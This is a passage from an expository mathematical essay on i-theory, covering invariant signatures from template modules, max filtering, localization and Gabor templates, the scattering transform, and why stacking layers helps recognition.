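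A module with K random templates estimates this distance by averaging over its own templates, much as a pollster estimates an election result from a sample of voters. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that the chance of an error larger than ε falls exponentially with K. If all the distances among n images are to be accurate at the same time, the chance of error must be small enough to cover roughly n²/2 pairs. This leads to the condition

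K ≥ (2/(cε²)) × log(n/δ)

Every estimate is then within ε of the true distance with probability at least 1 − δ². For 1,000 images, with ε = δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the bound gives 200 × log(10,000), or about 1,840 templates, with 99% confidence. The paper does not give a value for c, but the textbook form of Hoeffding's inequality has c = 2, which halves the number to about 920.

The number of templates needed depends much more on precision than on the number of images. A million images need about 3,220 templates instead of 1,840, but reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number by 100. The module also has to store every transformed version of every template, so with 1,840 templates and 360 rotations it stores about 660,000 patterns.

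The bound does not guarantee that the module can distinguish every pair of orbits. Anselmi and colleagues point out that if the estimated distance between two images is zero, the true distance is only known to be at most ε, so the images may still belong to different orbits. The theorem does not establish how far apart the orbits of two different faces are. If their distance is 0.05, a guarantee with ε = 0.1 does not ensure that the module can distinguish them. The guarantee also covers only n images that are fixed before the templates are drawn. Anselmi and colleagues state that it extends to all images in a bounded region, with K proportional to the number of pixels, but they omit the proof.

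A single random template separates 1,000 images with probability one, but only if the module records its responses with unlimited precision. The 1,840 templates given by the formula make the distances accurate, which is more useful when a module has few thresholds and noisy inputs.

### What the proofs assume

Moving the transformation to the template requires the group to act unitarily, which means that transforming two images in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged. Shifts with wrap-around and rotations preserve the dot product, but enlargement does not. Stretching (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) to twice their width gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and their dot product rises from 1 to 2. Anselmi and colleagues solve this by rescaling every pattern to unit length, which makes the dot product 0.71 both before and after stretching.

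They also subtract the mean of each image, so a module gives the same signature to two pictures that differ only in brightness or contrast. This usually helps recognition, but the signature can then distinguish only images that still differ after normalisation. When I, I′ and the template (1, 1, 0, 0) are all normalised, the responses are 1, 0, −1, 0 for I and 0, 0, 0, 0 for I′. The maximum and the squares still separate the two images, but the plain average is zero for both.

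The selectivity proof also requires a compact group. In-plane rotations are compact, and so are shifts with wrap-around. Shifts along an endless line are not, because infinitely many equal stretches can't all have the same probability and add up to 1. A small object would also miss almost all the shifted templates, so the average response would be zero. The 2015 preprint and the 2016 version also require the group to be Abelian, meaning the order of two transformations doesn't matter. Shifts combined with rotations don't meet this condition, since turning a picture and then shifting it gives a different result from shifting it first. The Abelian assumption seems unnecessary, because none of the three steps uses it and the 2014 proof does without it.

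The selectivity proof requires a compact group. Anselmi and Poggio (2022) state that the algorithm achieves exact invariance and any desired selectivity for the affine group, which contains all shifts, rotations, changes of scale and their combinations. But the affine group is not compact, so the proof does not cover it.

One of the published theorems is wrong as stated. In an appendix to the 2015 preprint, and again in the published version, Anselmi and colleagues replace the histogram with moments, but they take the absolute value of each response before raising it to a power. An image and its negative then always have the same signature, because reversing the sign of every pixel only reverses the sign of every response. For example, after normalisation, (1, 0, 0, 0), a bright spot on a dark background, is the exact negative of (0, 1, 1, 1), a dark spot on a bright one, and no shift turns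 one into the other. The theorem can be corrected by using the moments in the 2014 paper, which keep the sign of the response and determine the distribution because the responses are bounded. With the normalised bright spot as the template, the average of the cubes is 0.22 for the bright spot and −0.22 for the dark one, whereas a module that pools only squares cannot tell them apart.

### Stability to noise

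Cameras and neurons are noisy, so two pictures of the same object never match exactly. A useful signature should therefore change little when the image changes little. In 2014 Anselmi and colleagues proved that the distance between two signatures is at most the distance between the closest members of the two orbits, provided that the number of thresholds times the steepest slope of the nonlinearity is at most 1. With ten thresholds, for example, the slope can be at most 0.1.

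A step function is infinitely steep, so this theorem excludes the nonlinearity that the selectivity proof uses. In the four-pixel example, suppose I′ = (1, 0, 1, 0) changes slightly to (1.01, 0, 0.99, 0). The responses to (1, 1, 0, 0) change from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 1.01, 0.99, 0.99, 1.01, and the share at or below 1 falls from 1 to 1/2. This tiny amount of noise changes the signature as much as a different object might. The group suggests replacing the step with a smooth sigmoid, which solves this problem if the slope is gentle enough.

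The theorem also only limits how far apart signatures can be, so a signature that is always zero satisfies it. Robust recognition also requires that orbits far apart have signatures far apart, because otherwise a little noise in the signature could cause one object to be mistaken for another. A map with both guarantees is called bilipschitz, which here means that the distance between two signatures is at least some fixed fraction and at most some fixed multiple of the distance between the orbits. In 2016 Anselmi and colleagues left this question for future work, and in 2022 Anselmi and Poggio still described the signature's robustness to noise as an open problem.

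### Max filtering

By then mathematicians had solved much of the problem for maximum pooling. In *Group-invariant max filtering*, Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) study the max filter, which is the largest dot product between an image and any transformed version of a template. A max filter is an HW module with maximum pooling.

They proved that for any finite group of transformations that preserve dot products, 2d templates separate all orbits of images with d pixels. Random templates work, because the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible choices. Eight templates are enough for images with four pixels, and 20,000 are enough for images with 10,000 pixels. The number grows much faster than log n, but the result holds for every possible image at once and is exact, with no ε.

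The proof works by counting dimensions. If a template z gives two images x and y the same maximum, then z has the same dot product with some version of x as with some version of y, so z lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes. For I and I′, these hyperplanes contain exactly the templates in which two neighbouring pixels are equal, counting the last and first pixels as neighbours. Any template with no two neighbouring pixels equal therefore separates I and I′. The template (3, 1, 2, 0), for example, has a maximum of 4 for I and 5 for I′. Each further template removes one dimension from the set of image pairs that the module still fails to separate. That set has at most 2d − 1 dimensions, ignoring the overall scale of the pair, so 2d templates leave no such pairs.

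The templates must be generic. Cahill and colleagues show that if all the templates are cosine waves on a circle, the max filters compute the strength of each frequency in the signal. A pattern and its mirror image have the same frequency strengths, so no number of cosine templates will separate them. Cosine templates fail because they are symmetric. Any template that is a shifted copy of its own mirror image, like (1, 1, 0, 0), gives a pattern and its mirror image the same set of responses, whatever the pooling method.

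The same paper gave the first known guarantee in both directions for a general class of groups. Each template has one version that best matches x and one that best matches y, so there are |G|² possible pairs of versions, and at least 1/|G|² of the templates share the same pair. For those templates, the difference between the two outputs is the dot product of the template with one fixed vector, and random templates are unlikely to all be nearly perpendicular to that vector.

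The guarantee is numerically very weak. For four pixels and four shifts, the theorem requires about 5,250 random templates. With these, the distance between two signatures is guaranteed to be between 0.002 and 72 times the distance between the orbits. The ratio of these two factors, the distortion, is about 33,000. With such a large distortion, some pairs of objects may have nearly identical signatures while other pairs, whose orbits are equally far apart, have very different ones.

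*Group-invariant max filtering* left open whether every set of max filters that separates all orbits is bilipschitz. *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) reports that this is true for finite groups, so 2d generic templates also give stability in both directions. The best general bound it quotes on the distortion of a large random set of templates grows roughly as |G|^(5/2) and does not depend on the number of pixels. The bound is about 890 for four shifts and about 4 million for 100 rotations.

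*Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) reports that mathematicians do not believe these bounds are tight. Mathematicians know the best possible value for some groups. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) states that for groups generated by reflections, such as all rearrangements of the pixels, d max filters followed by a linear map achieve the smallest distortion possible. Wrap-around shifts of four pixels are not such a group, so it remains uncertain how well random templates work in practice for images and shifts. The worst-case figures probably make max filters look worse than they are.

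Other constructions are possible but need longer signatures. *Tropical Invariants for Permutation Group Actions* (2025) uses additions and maxima to build separating, bilipschitz signatures for any group that permutes pixels, including shifts. Its theorem uses d + d!/|G| numbers, which for shifts is 10 for four pixels but 362,890 for ten. Twenty max filters would separate the same ten-pixel images.

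Maximum pooling is safer than averaging for preserving small differences between images. In the noise example, where (1, 0, 1, 0) became (1.01, 0, 0.99, 0), the maximum rose from 1 to 1.01, in proportion to the change in the image. The average of the squares rose only from 1 to 1.0001. Many networks use a nonlinearity called ReLU, which subtracts a threshold from the response and replaces any negative result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the average after the ReLU is 0.5 for both images, and it would differ only if the threshold were between 0.99 and 1.01. The 2026 paper on reflection groups cites a general result that adding up responses after a ReLU is not bilipschitz, even on average over random templates and thresholds. This means that the difference between two signatures can shrink much faster than the difference between the images, though there is a limit to how much faster.

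Real objects also bend and stretch, and no small group of transformations describes those changes. For images on an unbounded plane, Cahill and colleagues proved that when the group consists of shifts, distorting an image changes the output of a max filter with a smooth, localized template by at most an amount proportional to the distortion's strength. Strength here means the largest rate at which the displacement varies from one point to the next, so a uniform shift has zero strength and a slight slant in handwriting has little. The bound is like an earlier one for the scattering transform, a network of fixed wavelet filters that Stéphane Mallat developed, but without one of its terms. The result gives no lower bound on how much the output changes.

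For compact infinite groups, it is still unknown whether every separating set of max filters is bilipschitz. The 2025 paper on orbit spaces cites a proof of the bilipschitz property for generic templates if all orbits except the blank image's have the same dimension. Rotations of a picture through arbitrary angles fail this condition. A bull's-eye looks the same at every angle, so its orbit is a single point, while the orbit of almost any other picture is a closed curve. A module that stores 360 frames, one per degree, avoids this problem by treating the group as finite, but its invariance is then exact only for rotations by a whole number of degrees.

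## Partial invariance, Gabor filters and transformations that are not groups

With 360 stored frames, a module can cover every rotation of a picture to the nearest degree. Covering every shift and change of size would take infinitely many frames, because an object can always move further away. A module also receives input from only part of the picture, as a cell in V1 does from part of the visual field. Real modules therefore pool over a window, for example shifts of up to 10 pixels to either side. A window is sometimes better even when a module could cover every transformation, because a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after a half-turn.

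The earlier proof of invariance requires the whole group. When a module stores only a window of the group, moving the object shifts some responses out at one edge and others in at the opposite edge, so the pooled value can change.

### The localization condition

The pooled number stays the same if all the responses that cross the edges of the pooling window are zero. If G₀ is the window and g̃ is the object's movement, this localization condition requires the template response ⟨I, gt⟩ to be zero for every g that lies in only one of the two sets G₀ and g̃G₀. The module then pools the same nonzero responses before and after the movement, in a different order. Anselmi and colleagues proved in 2015 that this condition is enough for invariance.

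Suppose a module stores a template at every position from −10 to 10. The template extends 2 pixels to either side of its centre and the object extends 4, so they overlap only when their centres are at most 6 pixels apart. When the object is at position 0, the nonzero responses lie between −6 and 6, inside the window of stored positions. If the object moves 4 pixels to the right, they lie between −2 and 10, still inside. If it moves 5 pixels, the response at position 11 is lost and the average changes. In general, the signature stays the same for shifts of up to b − b′ − a, where b, b′ and a are the half-widths of the window, the object and the template. Here that is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 pixels.

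Localization is sufficient for invariance, but some modules do not need it. If a module pools by taking the maximum, only the best match has to stay inside the window. When that match occurs with the centres aligned, the maximum does not change for shifts of up to 10 pixels, instead of 4. Averaging can also be invariant without localization. If the picture consists of endless stripes that repeat every 7 pixels, each response that leaves the 21-position window is replaced by an equal one at the other end, so the average never changes, even if no response is zero. In 2014 Anselmi and colleagues noted the exception for periodic patterns, but still called localization "necessary and sufficient" for invariance to shifts and to changes of scale. A year later they left its necessity as an open question.

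The formula favours narrow templates, but they are less selective. Take the rows (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1) on a blank background. They are mirror images, and no shift turns one into the other. But both contain the same six patches of three neighbouring pixels, counting those that include some background: 001, 011, 110, 101, 010 and 100. Any template up to three pixels wide therefore gives both rows the same responses in a different order, whatever the pooling method. Only a template at least as wide as the objects can separate them.

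Two orbits that share an image are identical, and Anselmi and colleagues argued in 2014 that selectivity therefore carries over to windowed modules. But the proof that a module can tell orbits apart uses templates of every shape. No theorem in i-theory shows that a single windowed module can have both wide invariance and full selectivity.

### From localization to Gabor functions

For changes of scale, the condition concerns the frequencies in the image instead of positions. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a spatial frequency, which is its number of cycles per unit of length. Shrinking an object to half its size doubles all its frequencies. A template responds only if it shares some frequencies with the image.

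Suppose an object has frequencies from 2 to 4, a template has frequencies from 3 to 5, and the module stores the template at every size from one eighth to eight times the original. A stored copy overlaps the object in frequency only if it is between 0.75 and 2.5 times the original size. The object can then shrink sixfold or grow 3.2-fold before any nonzero response falls outside the range of stored sizes. If the template's frequencies run from 2 to 6, the object can shrink only fourfold or grow 2.7-fold. Scale invariance thus favours templates with a narrow frequency band, just as shift invariance favours templates that are narrow in space.

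No pattern can be as narrow as we like in both. A single bright pixel contains every frequency, while a wave with only one frequency goes on forever. The uncertainty principle, which physicists know from quantum mechanics, makes this precise: the spread of a function in space times its spread in frequency cannot be less than a fixed number. Gabor functions reach the minimum. A Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

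t(x) = e^(−x²/2σ²) × e^(iω₀x)

Here ω₀ is the frequency of the wave and σ is the width of the envelope. For σ = 4 pixels the two spreads are 2.8 and 0.18, and for σ = 2 they are 1.4 and 0.35, so the product is 0.5 in both cases. *Symmetry, Scaling, and Optimal Time-Frequency Concentration* (2025) confirms that the minimum is the same for every ω₀. The uncertainty principle therefore determines the shape of the template but not its width or frequency.

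Anselmi and colleagues concluded that Gabor functions are the best templates for simultaneous invariance to shifts and scale. This links the theory to the brain, because many simple cells in V1 respond roughly like Gabor functions. The derivation is weaker than the word "theorem" suggests. In 2014 they noted that exact localization in both space and frequency is impossible, and replaced exact invariance with ε-invariance, in which the signature may change by at most ε. They then conjectured that the best templates for ε-invariance fade out exponentially, "such as a Gaussian or a Gabor wavelet". In the next lines they presented the result for Gabor functions as a theorem that follows from "the reasonings above", with no further proof. In 2022 Anselmi and Poggio wrote that they "prove" the result.

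The missing step is a link between the range of ε-invariance and the particular spreads in the uncertainty principle. A Gabor function never falls exactly to zero, so it doesn't satisfy the localization condition for any window. How closely it comes to satisfying the condition depends on how we measure width. For scale, the relevant measure is the ratio between the highest and lowest frequencies. A template with frequencies from 10 to 12 has the same absolute bandwidth as one from 3 to 5, but it responds over a smaller range of sizes, and it need not be any wider in space. The comparison therefore makes sense only between templates with the same central frequency, as the 2022 version states it.

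The best function depends on how uncertainty is measured. *Orientation Scores should be a Piece of Cake* (2025) reports that Gabor functions minimise the product of the two spreads, but that a different family, Cauchy wavelets, minimises uncertainty for the group of shifts, rotations and changes of scale in the plane. For two measures designed for wavelet transforms, *Existence of Uncertainty Minimizers for the Continuous Wavelet Transform* (2021) proves that a best function exists but gives no formula for it. Functions of strictly finite width, such as a flat box repeatedly convolved with itself, can also come arbitrarily close to the Gabor minimum. The uncertainty argument gives a good reason for templates that are compact in both space and frequency, but it doesn't single out the Gabor function.

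A module that tolerates shifts and changes of scale together also needs a suitable window, because enlarging an image moves objects away from its centre. An object 10 pixels from the centre is 40 pixels from it after a fourfold enlargement. Poggio and colleagues therefore proposed a window that widens with template size. If the smallest templates cover shifts of up to 10 pixels, templates four times as large cover 40, which gives the same scale invariance at every position in the window. A window with the same range of shifts at every size gives uniform shift invariance, but the module tolerates little or no enlargement of objects near the window's edge.

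### Templates for one class of objects

So far the transformations have belonged to a group, and almost any template has worked. Anselmi and colleagues describe a second regime for changes that don't form a group, such as a head turning or a face smiling. In this regime, a module can be approximately invariant if its templates come from the same class as the object.

A turning head illustrates the reason for this restriction. Seen from far away, a point that is x to the side of the axis of rotation and z in front of it appears at x cos θ + z sin θ after a turn of θ. If the tip of the nose is 10 cm in front of the axis, a turn of 10 degrees moves it 1.7 cm across the picture. An ear 7 cm to the side, level with the axis, moves only 0.1 cm. A single frontal photograph records x but not z, so these movements can't be calculated from it alone. But most faces have similar depths, so stored views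 of other faces can supply the missing information. If a new face resembles a stored face from the front, it will probably also resemble it from the side, so its similarity to the best-matching stored view stays about the same when the head turns.

Anselmi and colleagues list three conditions for approximate invariance:

1. The response is close to 1 when the template and the image show the same view, and close to 0 when the views differ by more than a small amount.
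2. The image changes in the same way as the template.
3. The change is smooth.

The argument uses a linear approximation of the change around one view. Small changes then add up as shifts do, and the localization argument works as before, provided the response falls to zero within the pooling window and the approximation holds throughout it.

Taken literally, these requirements conflict. Suppose a two-pixel image (1, 0) changes into (cos r, sin r) as r increases. Its response to the template (1, 0) is cos r, which falls to zero at 90 degrees. The linear approximation of the image is (1, r), whose response is always 1, so the fall comes entirely from the terms that the approximation leaves out. The argument works better if we approximate the movement of points across the picture instead of the brightness of pixels, because a patch that shifts can lose all overlap with a template.

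A theorem by Maurer and Poggio in the 2014 paper supports this reading. Within a small patch, a smooth movement differs from a plain shift by at most K_x δt + K_t t²/2, where δ is the patch's radius, t is the amount of change, K_x measures how much the speed varies across the patch, and K_t is the largest acceleration. If we model a head as an upright cylinder with a radius of 10 cm, a 2 cm wide patch at the front moves about 1.7 cm when the head turns 10 degrees, and the error is at most 0.06 cm. When the head turns 30 degrees, the patch moves about 5 cm and the error is at most 0.85 cm.

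The approximation therefore holds only near one view. Anselmi and colleagues suggest several key views, for example at 30, 90 and 120 degrees to either side, each with its own module and range of invariance. They didn't work out the total error, and in 2022 Anselmi and Poggio wrote that they had no general bounds and suspected that none exist.

### Turning heads, unfamiliar objects and clutter

*The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015) tested both regimes in simulations. A model was given one picture of an object and had to rank other pictures of that object above pictures of different objects. Each module stored the views of one template object, and none of the test objects was a template.

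The test of shifts used 100 faces and 100 patterns of random noise. Recognition was equally good at every position tested, up to 40 pixels from the centre, both for faces with noise templates and for noise with face templates. This agrees with the theory.

The simulations of rotation in depth used rendered faces and two kinds of artificial object, cones with bumps and pyramids between two walls, rotated up to 95 degrees to either side. Pooling gave better results than a direct comparison of pixels only when the templates came from the same class as the test objects. Templates from the wrong class made the results worse. The simulations were small, with 10 template objects and 10 test objects per run, and the faces had no texture. The results support the claim that invariance transfers within a class and not between classes, but don't show how well the method would work on photographs. A later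 section covers results on photographs of faces.

**Self-occlusion.** The theorem about small patches assumes that no visible part of the surface disappears, but a turning head hides part of its surface. On the cylinder, a 30-degree turn hides one sixth of the surface that was visible at first, although this part took up only about 7% of the original picture's width. A 90-degree turn hides half of the visible surface and half of the picture. Class-specific templates can still help, because a stored profile contains the side of a face that the frontal photograph lacks. But this is a guess about the new face based on other faces. If two people look alike from the front but have different profiles, a module cannot predict the difference from one frontal photograph.

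Leibo and colleagues also devised an index of how similarly two objects change. They rendered a video of each object making the same turn, subtracted successive frames, and computed the dot products of the two objects' difference images. Faces had the highest average index of the natural categories they tested. The index was very low for chairs and lowest for bent wire shapes resembling paper clips. Each wire shape has its own 3D structure, so experience with one doesn't help with another. A module can then only store views of that particular object and interpolate between them.

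They then sorted 156 objects into groups by this index. This put 64% of the animals, 44% of the chairs and none of the faces in groups of one. The largest face group was better than the complete set of templates at judging whether two pictures from different viewpoints showed the same person. But every group did about equally well at telling cars from airplanes. Class-specific invariance therefore seems to matter much more for telling members of a class apart than for assigning objects to very different categories. This limits how much of ordinary recognition the second regime can explain.

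The localization condition applies to everything in the picture, so clutter, even a single second object, can break it. The module with half-widths 10, 4 and 2 gives an object a constant signature if its centre is within 4 pixels of the middle of the window, but it gives a nonzero response to any object of that size within 16 pixels. A second object 12 pixels away therefore changes the signature of a centred object, by an amount that varies as the second object moves.

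Anselmi and colleagues argued in 2014 that class-specific templates tolerate clutter if the clutter resembles random noise. Two random patterns of 10,000 pixels, scaled to unit length, typically have a dot product of about 0.01, compared with 1 for a perfect match. A face template should also respond weakly to a tree or a wall. But a second face beside the first resembles the templates as much as the first does, so this argument fails for crowds.

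### Small deformations and the scattering transform

Exact invariance to every deformation of an object would be a mistake, since a large enough one can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. Anselmi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the natural requirement for deformations is stability, meaning that a small one should change the signature only a little.

Mallat's scattering transform has this property. For a deformation that moves each point x by τ(x), Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, defined stability by the bound

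‖Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)‖ ≤ C‖f‖ × (sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|)

where f is the image, L_τ f is the deformed image, Φ is the representation and C is a constant. The gradient ∇τ measures how fast the displacement varies from point to point, and Hτ measures how fast that rate itself varies. Both are zero for a uniform shift, so a representation that satisfies the bound is also invariant to shifts.

Shift invariance alone doesn't give this stability. Shifting a signal doesn't change the strengths of its frequencies, but stretching it by 1% moves a component at frequency 10 by about 0.1 and one at frequency 1,000 by about 10. If each component is 1 wide, the high one no longer overlaps its old position. Mallat's solution was to use wavelets, short waves whose bandwidth grows in proportion to their frequency. A 1% stretch then moves every component by the same small fraction of the bandwidth of the wavelet at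 its frequency.

The transform works in four steps:

1. Compare the image with wavelets of several sizes and orientations at every position.
2. Take the modulus of each response, which is its size without its sign or phase.
3. Average the moduli over a window and output the result.
4. Treat the moduli from step 2 as new images and repeat, which recovers detail that the averaging removed.

Steps 1 to 3 are an HW module with wavelets as templates, the modulus as the nonlinearity and averaging as the pooling. Mallat proved that the windowed transform satisfies a deformation bound, never increases the distance between two images and, for suitable wavelets, preserves an image's total energy. With a finite window, a shift still changes the output slightly, but the change approaches zero as the window grows. Unlike exact localization, this approximate invariance doesn't require an isolated object.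 *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the deformation bound to several other ways of measuring the size of a signal and leaves one case open, where the answer is "most likely no".

Anselmi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that this property "is not valid in general for our scheme". It can fail because i-theory allows any template. An HW module with endless waves as templates and squared responses measures the strength of each frequency, which is the representation that fails under a 1% stretch. Their stability theorem doesn't help, because it bounds the change in the signature by the change in the pixels, which can be large even when the deformation is tiny. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a 1% stretch shifts them by half a cycle at 200 pixels from the centre, so light stripes fall where dark ones were and the pixels there change as much as they can. The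 group instead proposes a hierarchy in which small parts of an object are each almost invariant, and describes this as an approximation to Mallat's property that can be made as close as desired.

Stability under deformation may be a better argument for Gabor-like templates than the uncertainty principle, because it has been proved and doesn't depend on a particular measure of width. But many wavelets have this stability, so it doesn't explain why templates should have the Gabor shape in particular.

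The scattering transform has no counterpart to class-specific templates. If a smile moves the corner of the mouth by 1 cm and leaves the cheek 4 cm away where it was, the displacement changes by 0.25 cm per centimetre. The gradient term of Mallat's bound is then 25 times as large as for a 1% stretch, so the bound may allow a large change in the output. The bound is the same for a face as for any other image. Templates of other people smiling could make a module tolerate this change, but i-theory has no comparable bound on the error.

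## What stacking modules adds

A single HW module can be invariant to every shift of an isolated object. Its window can be as large as the picture, and Anselmi and colleagues noted in 2014 that widening the window doesn't reduce selectivity if the module pools with histograms. Since one layer seems to be enough for this, a theory of the ventral stream, which has several areas in sequence, or of convolutional networks, which have many layers, has to explain what the other layers are for.

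### Covariance

A second layer can handle larger shifts only if the first layer's output still reflects them. Suppose a layer applies the same module at every position, pooling over a small window each time. Its output is a list of numbers, one per position, which the next layer can process as a new image. The layer is covariant if transforming the input transforms this list in the same way.

Take a row of eight pixels with wrap-around and the template "two adjacent bright pixels". Each module takes the maximum response at its own position and its two neighbours:

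| Image | Responses | Module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The image and the list of outputs both moved one step to the right, so the layer as a whole is covariant. The first two modules still give 2, so they are invariant to this small shift.

The proof for any group takes a few lines. Let μ(I)(g) be the output of the module at g, which averages η(⟨I, ht⟩) over all h in the window gG₀. If the image changes from I to qI, then

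- μ(qI)(g) is the average of η(⟨qI, ht⟩) over h in gG₀.
- This equals the average of η(⟨I, q⁻¹ht⟩) over the same h, because the transformation can move from the image to the template.
- Writing h′ for q⁻¹h turns this into the average of η(⟨I, h′t⟩) over h′ in q⁻¹gG₀, which is μ(I)(q⁻¹g).

After a transformation q of the image, the module at g gives the output that the module at q⁻¹g gave before. The next layer's input therefore transforms as the image did, so the same proof applies to that layer and to every layer above it.

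The proof requires a module at every position, all with the same templates. Many convolutional networks don't meet this condition because they keep only every second output to save computation. In the example, that leaves 2, 1, 0, 1 for the first image and 2, 2, 0, 0 for the second, which are not shifted versions of each other. Such a layer is covariant only for shifts by an even number of pixels.

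### Wholes and parts

The second layer compares the first layer's output with templates of its own and pools over a wider window. For average pooling, the earlier formula guarantees invariance to shifts of up to b − b′ − a, where b is the half-width of the window, b′ that of the input pattern and a that of the template. In the second layer, b′ is the half-width of the first layer's output, which is wider than the object because every module whose window touches the object responds.

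Suppose the first layer has a window of half-width 4 and a template of half-width 1. An isolated detail of half-width 1 gets the same signature for shifts of up to 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 pixels. An object of half-width 6 is too wide for this layer, and the layer's output for it has half-width 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. If the second layer has a window of half-width 20 and a template of half-width 2, the signature stays the same for shifts of the whole object of up to 20 − 11 − 2 = 7 pixels.

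Anselmi and colleagues call the general result the "whole and parts" theorem. If the windows are nested and the last one covers the whole group, then for every transformation, the signature is invariant from some layer onward. They define a part as a piece of the image whose signature at a given layer is invariant to transformations within that layer's pooling range. Whether a piece counts as a part depends on its size and surroundings, not its meaning, so half an eye can be a part just as a whole eye can.

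The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the last layer alone is enough to satisfy it. The guaranteed range grows from one layer to the next only if each window is more than twice as wide as the one before. With templates of half-width 1 and the same small detail, three layers with windows of half-width 4, 8 and 16 tolerate shifts of 2, 1 and 0 pixels, while windows of half-width 4, 12 and 36 tolerate 2, 5 and 16. Stacking can even reduce tolerance to shifts of a whole object. A single layer with a window of half-width 20 and a template of half-width 1 would tolerate 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 pixels, compared with 7 for the two-layer example above.

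### Why one wide layer is not enough

Stacking helps when parts of an object move relative to each other. For example, an object might consist of two bright dots six pixels apart, each of which then moves one pixel inwards. A single layer that stores the whole object has a best match of 2 before the move and 1 after. In a two-layer network, the first layer can look for single dots and take the maximum over three neighbouring positions, so each dot produces a run of three 1s. A second-layer template with two 1s six positions apart then has a best match of 2 both before and after. The network can still tell the two arrangements apart, because a second-layer template with 1s three positions apart gives 1 before and 2 after.

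A single layer could handle such changes by storing every arrangement, but ten dots with three possible positions each have nearly 60,000 arrangements. This is probably the best argument for depth in i-theory. Poggio and colleagues made it in 2012, writing that one layer is not robust to local perturbations without a "prohibitively large" set of templates. In 2014 the group illustrated it with HMAX and a picture of a face whose eyes had been moved closer together. The signature of a first-layer module covering the left eye stayed the same, and the second-layer signature of the whole face changed only moderately. The example shows how the mechanism works, but it is too small to show how often it helps, since it covers one deformation of one picture.

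The other reasons the group gives are less conclusive:

- **Signatures for parts.** Recognising a scene requires signatures for objects and their parts as well as for the whole picture. But the group conceded that a visual system could have narrow and wide single layers side by side. Stacking has the further advantage that larger patterns can reuse the same parts, which may save storage.
- **Wiring.** A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 positions, several times as many as a cortical neuron has synapses. A complex cell therefore can't pool over all of them directly. However, this only requires pooling in stages. The maximum of several partial maxima is the overall maximum, so no second set of templates is needed.
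- **Clutter.** Small windows at many positions make it more likely that some module sees an object without its neighbours. The group's view of this changed. The 2012 report called the one-layer design "optimal for clutter", while the 2014 paper described hierarchies as better. It added that no purely feedforward hierarchy can fully solve the problem.
- **Class-specific invariance.** A layer that tolerates turns of the head is easier to build if the layers below have already removed changes of position and size.

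Smale, Rosasco and colleagues (2008) compared one stage of matching and pooling with two in *Mathematics of the neural response*. They classified handwritten digits from 2 to 9 by finding the most similar of 40 labelled images, five per digit. Two stages were more accurate than one, and both were more accurate than comparing pixels. When the researchers also shifted the digits at random, two stages were generally better for shifts of up to about 20% of the picture's width. One stage was more robust to very large shifts, which they suspected was because those shifts cut off parts of the digits. The study is small, and the researchers chose the patch sizes by their accuracy on the task, which favours the two-stage network because it has one more size to tune.

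Other explanations of depth start from the data. Tomasini and Wyart (2024) note in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* that networks less sensitive to smooth deformations of images tend to perform better. They set out to explain this together with the idea that depth lets networks build complex features from simple ones.

### Turning the output into a new input

Diagrams of stacked modules don't show a problem that arises in going from one layer to two. In the selectivity proof, a module's output for each template is a probability distribution of responses. The next layer has to take dot products, but the space of distributions has no natural dot product, as Anselmi and colleagues pointed out in 2015. It isn't even closed under addition, since the probabilities in the sum of two distributions add up to 2.

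They solved this by mapping each distribution to a vector. One way is to use the square roots of the shares as the vector's entries. In the earlier four-pixel example, the responses of I = (1, 1, 0, 0) to the template (1, 1, 0, 0) were 0, 1 and 2 with shares 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and those of I′ = (1, 0, 1, 0) were all 1. This gives the vectors (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) for I and (0, 1, 0) for I′. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.71 with the other, so a second layer can distinguish them.

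Another method defines the similarity of two distributions as the average similarity between a response from one and a response from the other. If the similarity of two responses is their product, the result depends only on the averages of the distributions. Both averages are 1 in this example, so the second layer would receive identical inputs.

The paper proves that a layer followed by such a mapping is still covariant, so a second layer can pool its output in the usual way. Further layers would represent "distributions of distributions". The paper leaves for future work how the number and properties of the layers affect the representation, and it contains no proof that two layers together are selective.

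*A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, Part I* (Mairal, 2019) uses a similar construction for convolutional networks. It maps each patch of a layer's output into a new space, where the dot product of two mapped patches is given by a kernel that depends on the lengths of the original patches and the angle between them.

### The withdrawn conjecture

The group first hoped that each layer could handle a different type of transformation, with one providing invariance to shifts, the next to rotations, and so on. This would save a lot of storage. A single module that covers every combination of 1,000 shifts and 360 rotations needs 360,000 versions of each template, whereas two specialized layers would need only 1,360.

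Anselmi and colleagues later withdrew the conjecture, stating that such a division is impossible in general and citing their "Magic Materials" paper for the proof. For example, suppose the first layer stores a horizontal bar at every position and pools over all of them. It responds strongly to a picture of a horizontal line and weakly when the picture is rotated by 90 degrees. The weak response can't be predicted from the strong one, so the layer isn't covariant with rotation and the next layer cannot pool over rotations.

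If the first layer also stores the bar in every orientation, turning the picture only rearranges the outputs among the orientations, and the second layer can pool over them. Pooling in two steps then works, but the saving disappears because the first layer has to store all 360,000 versions. Pooling over rotations first and shifts second still fails. A layer that pools over rotations about the centre of the picture is not covariant with shifts, because rotating an off-centre object also moves it around the picture.

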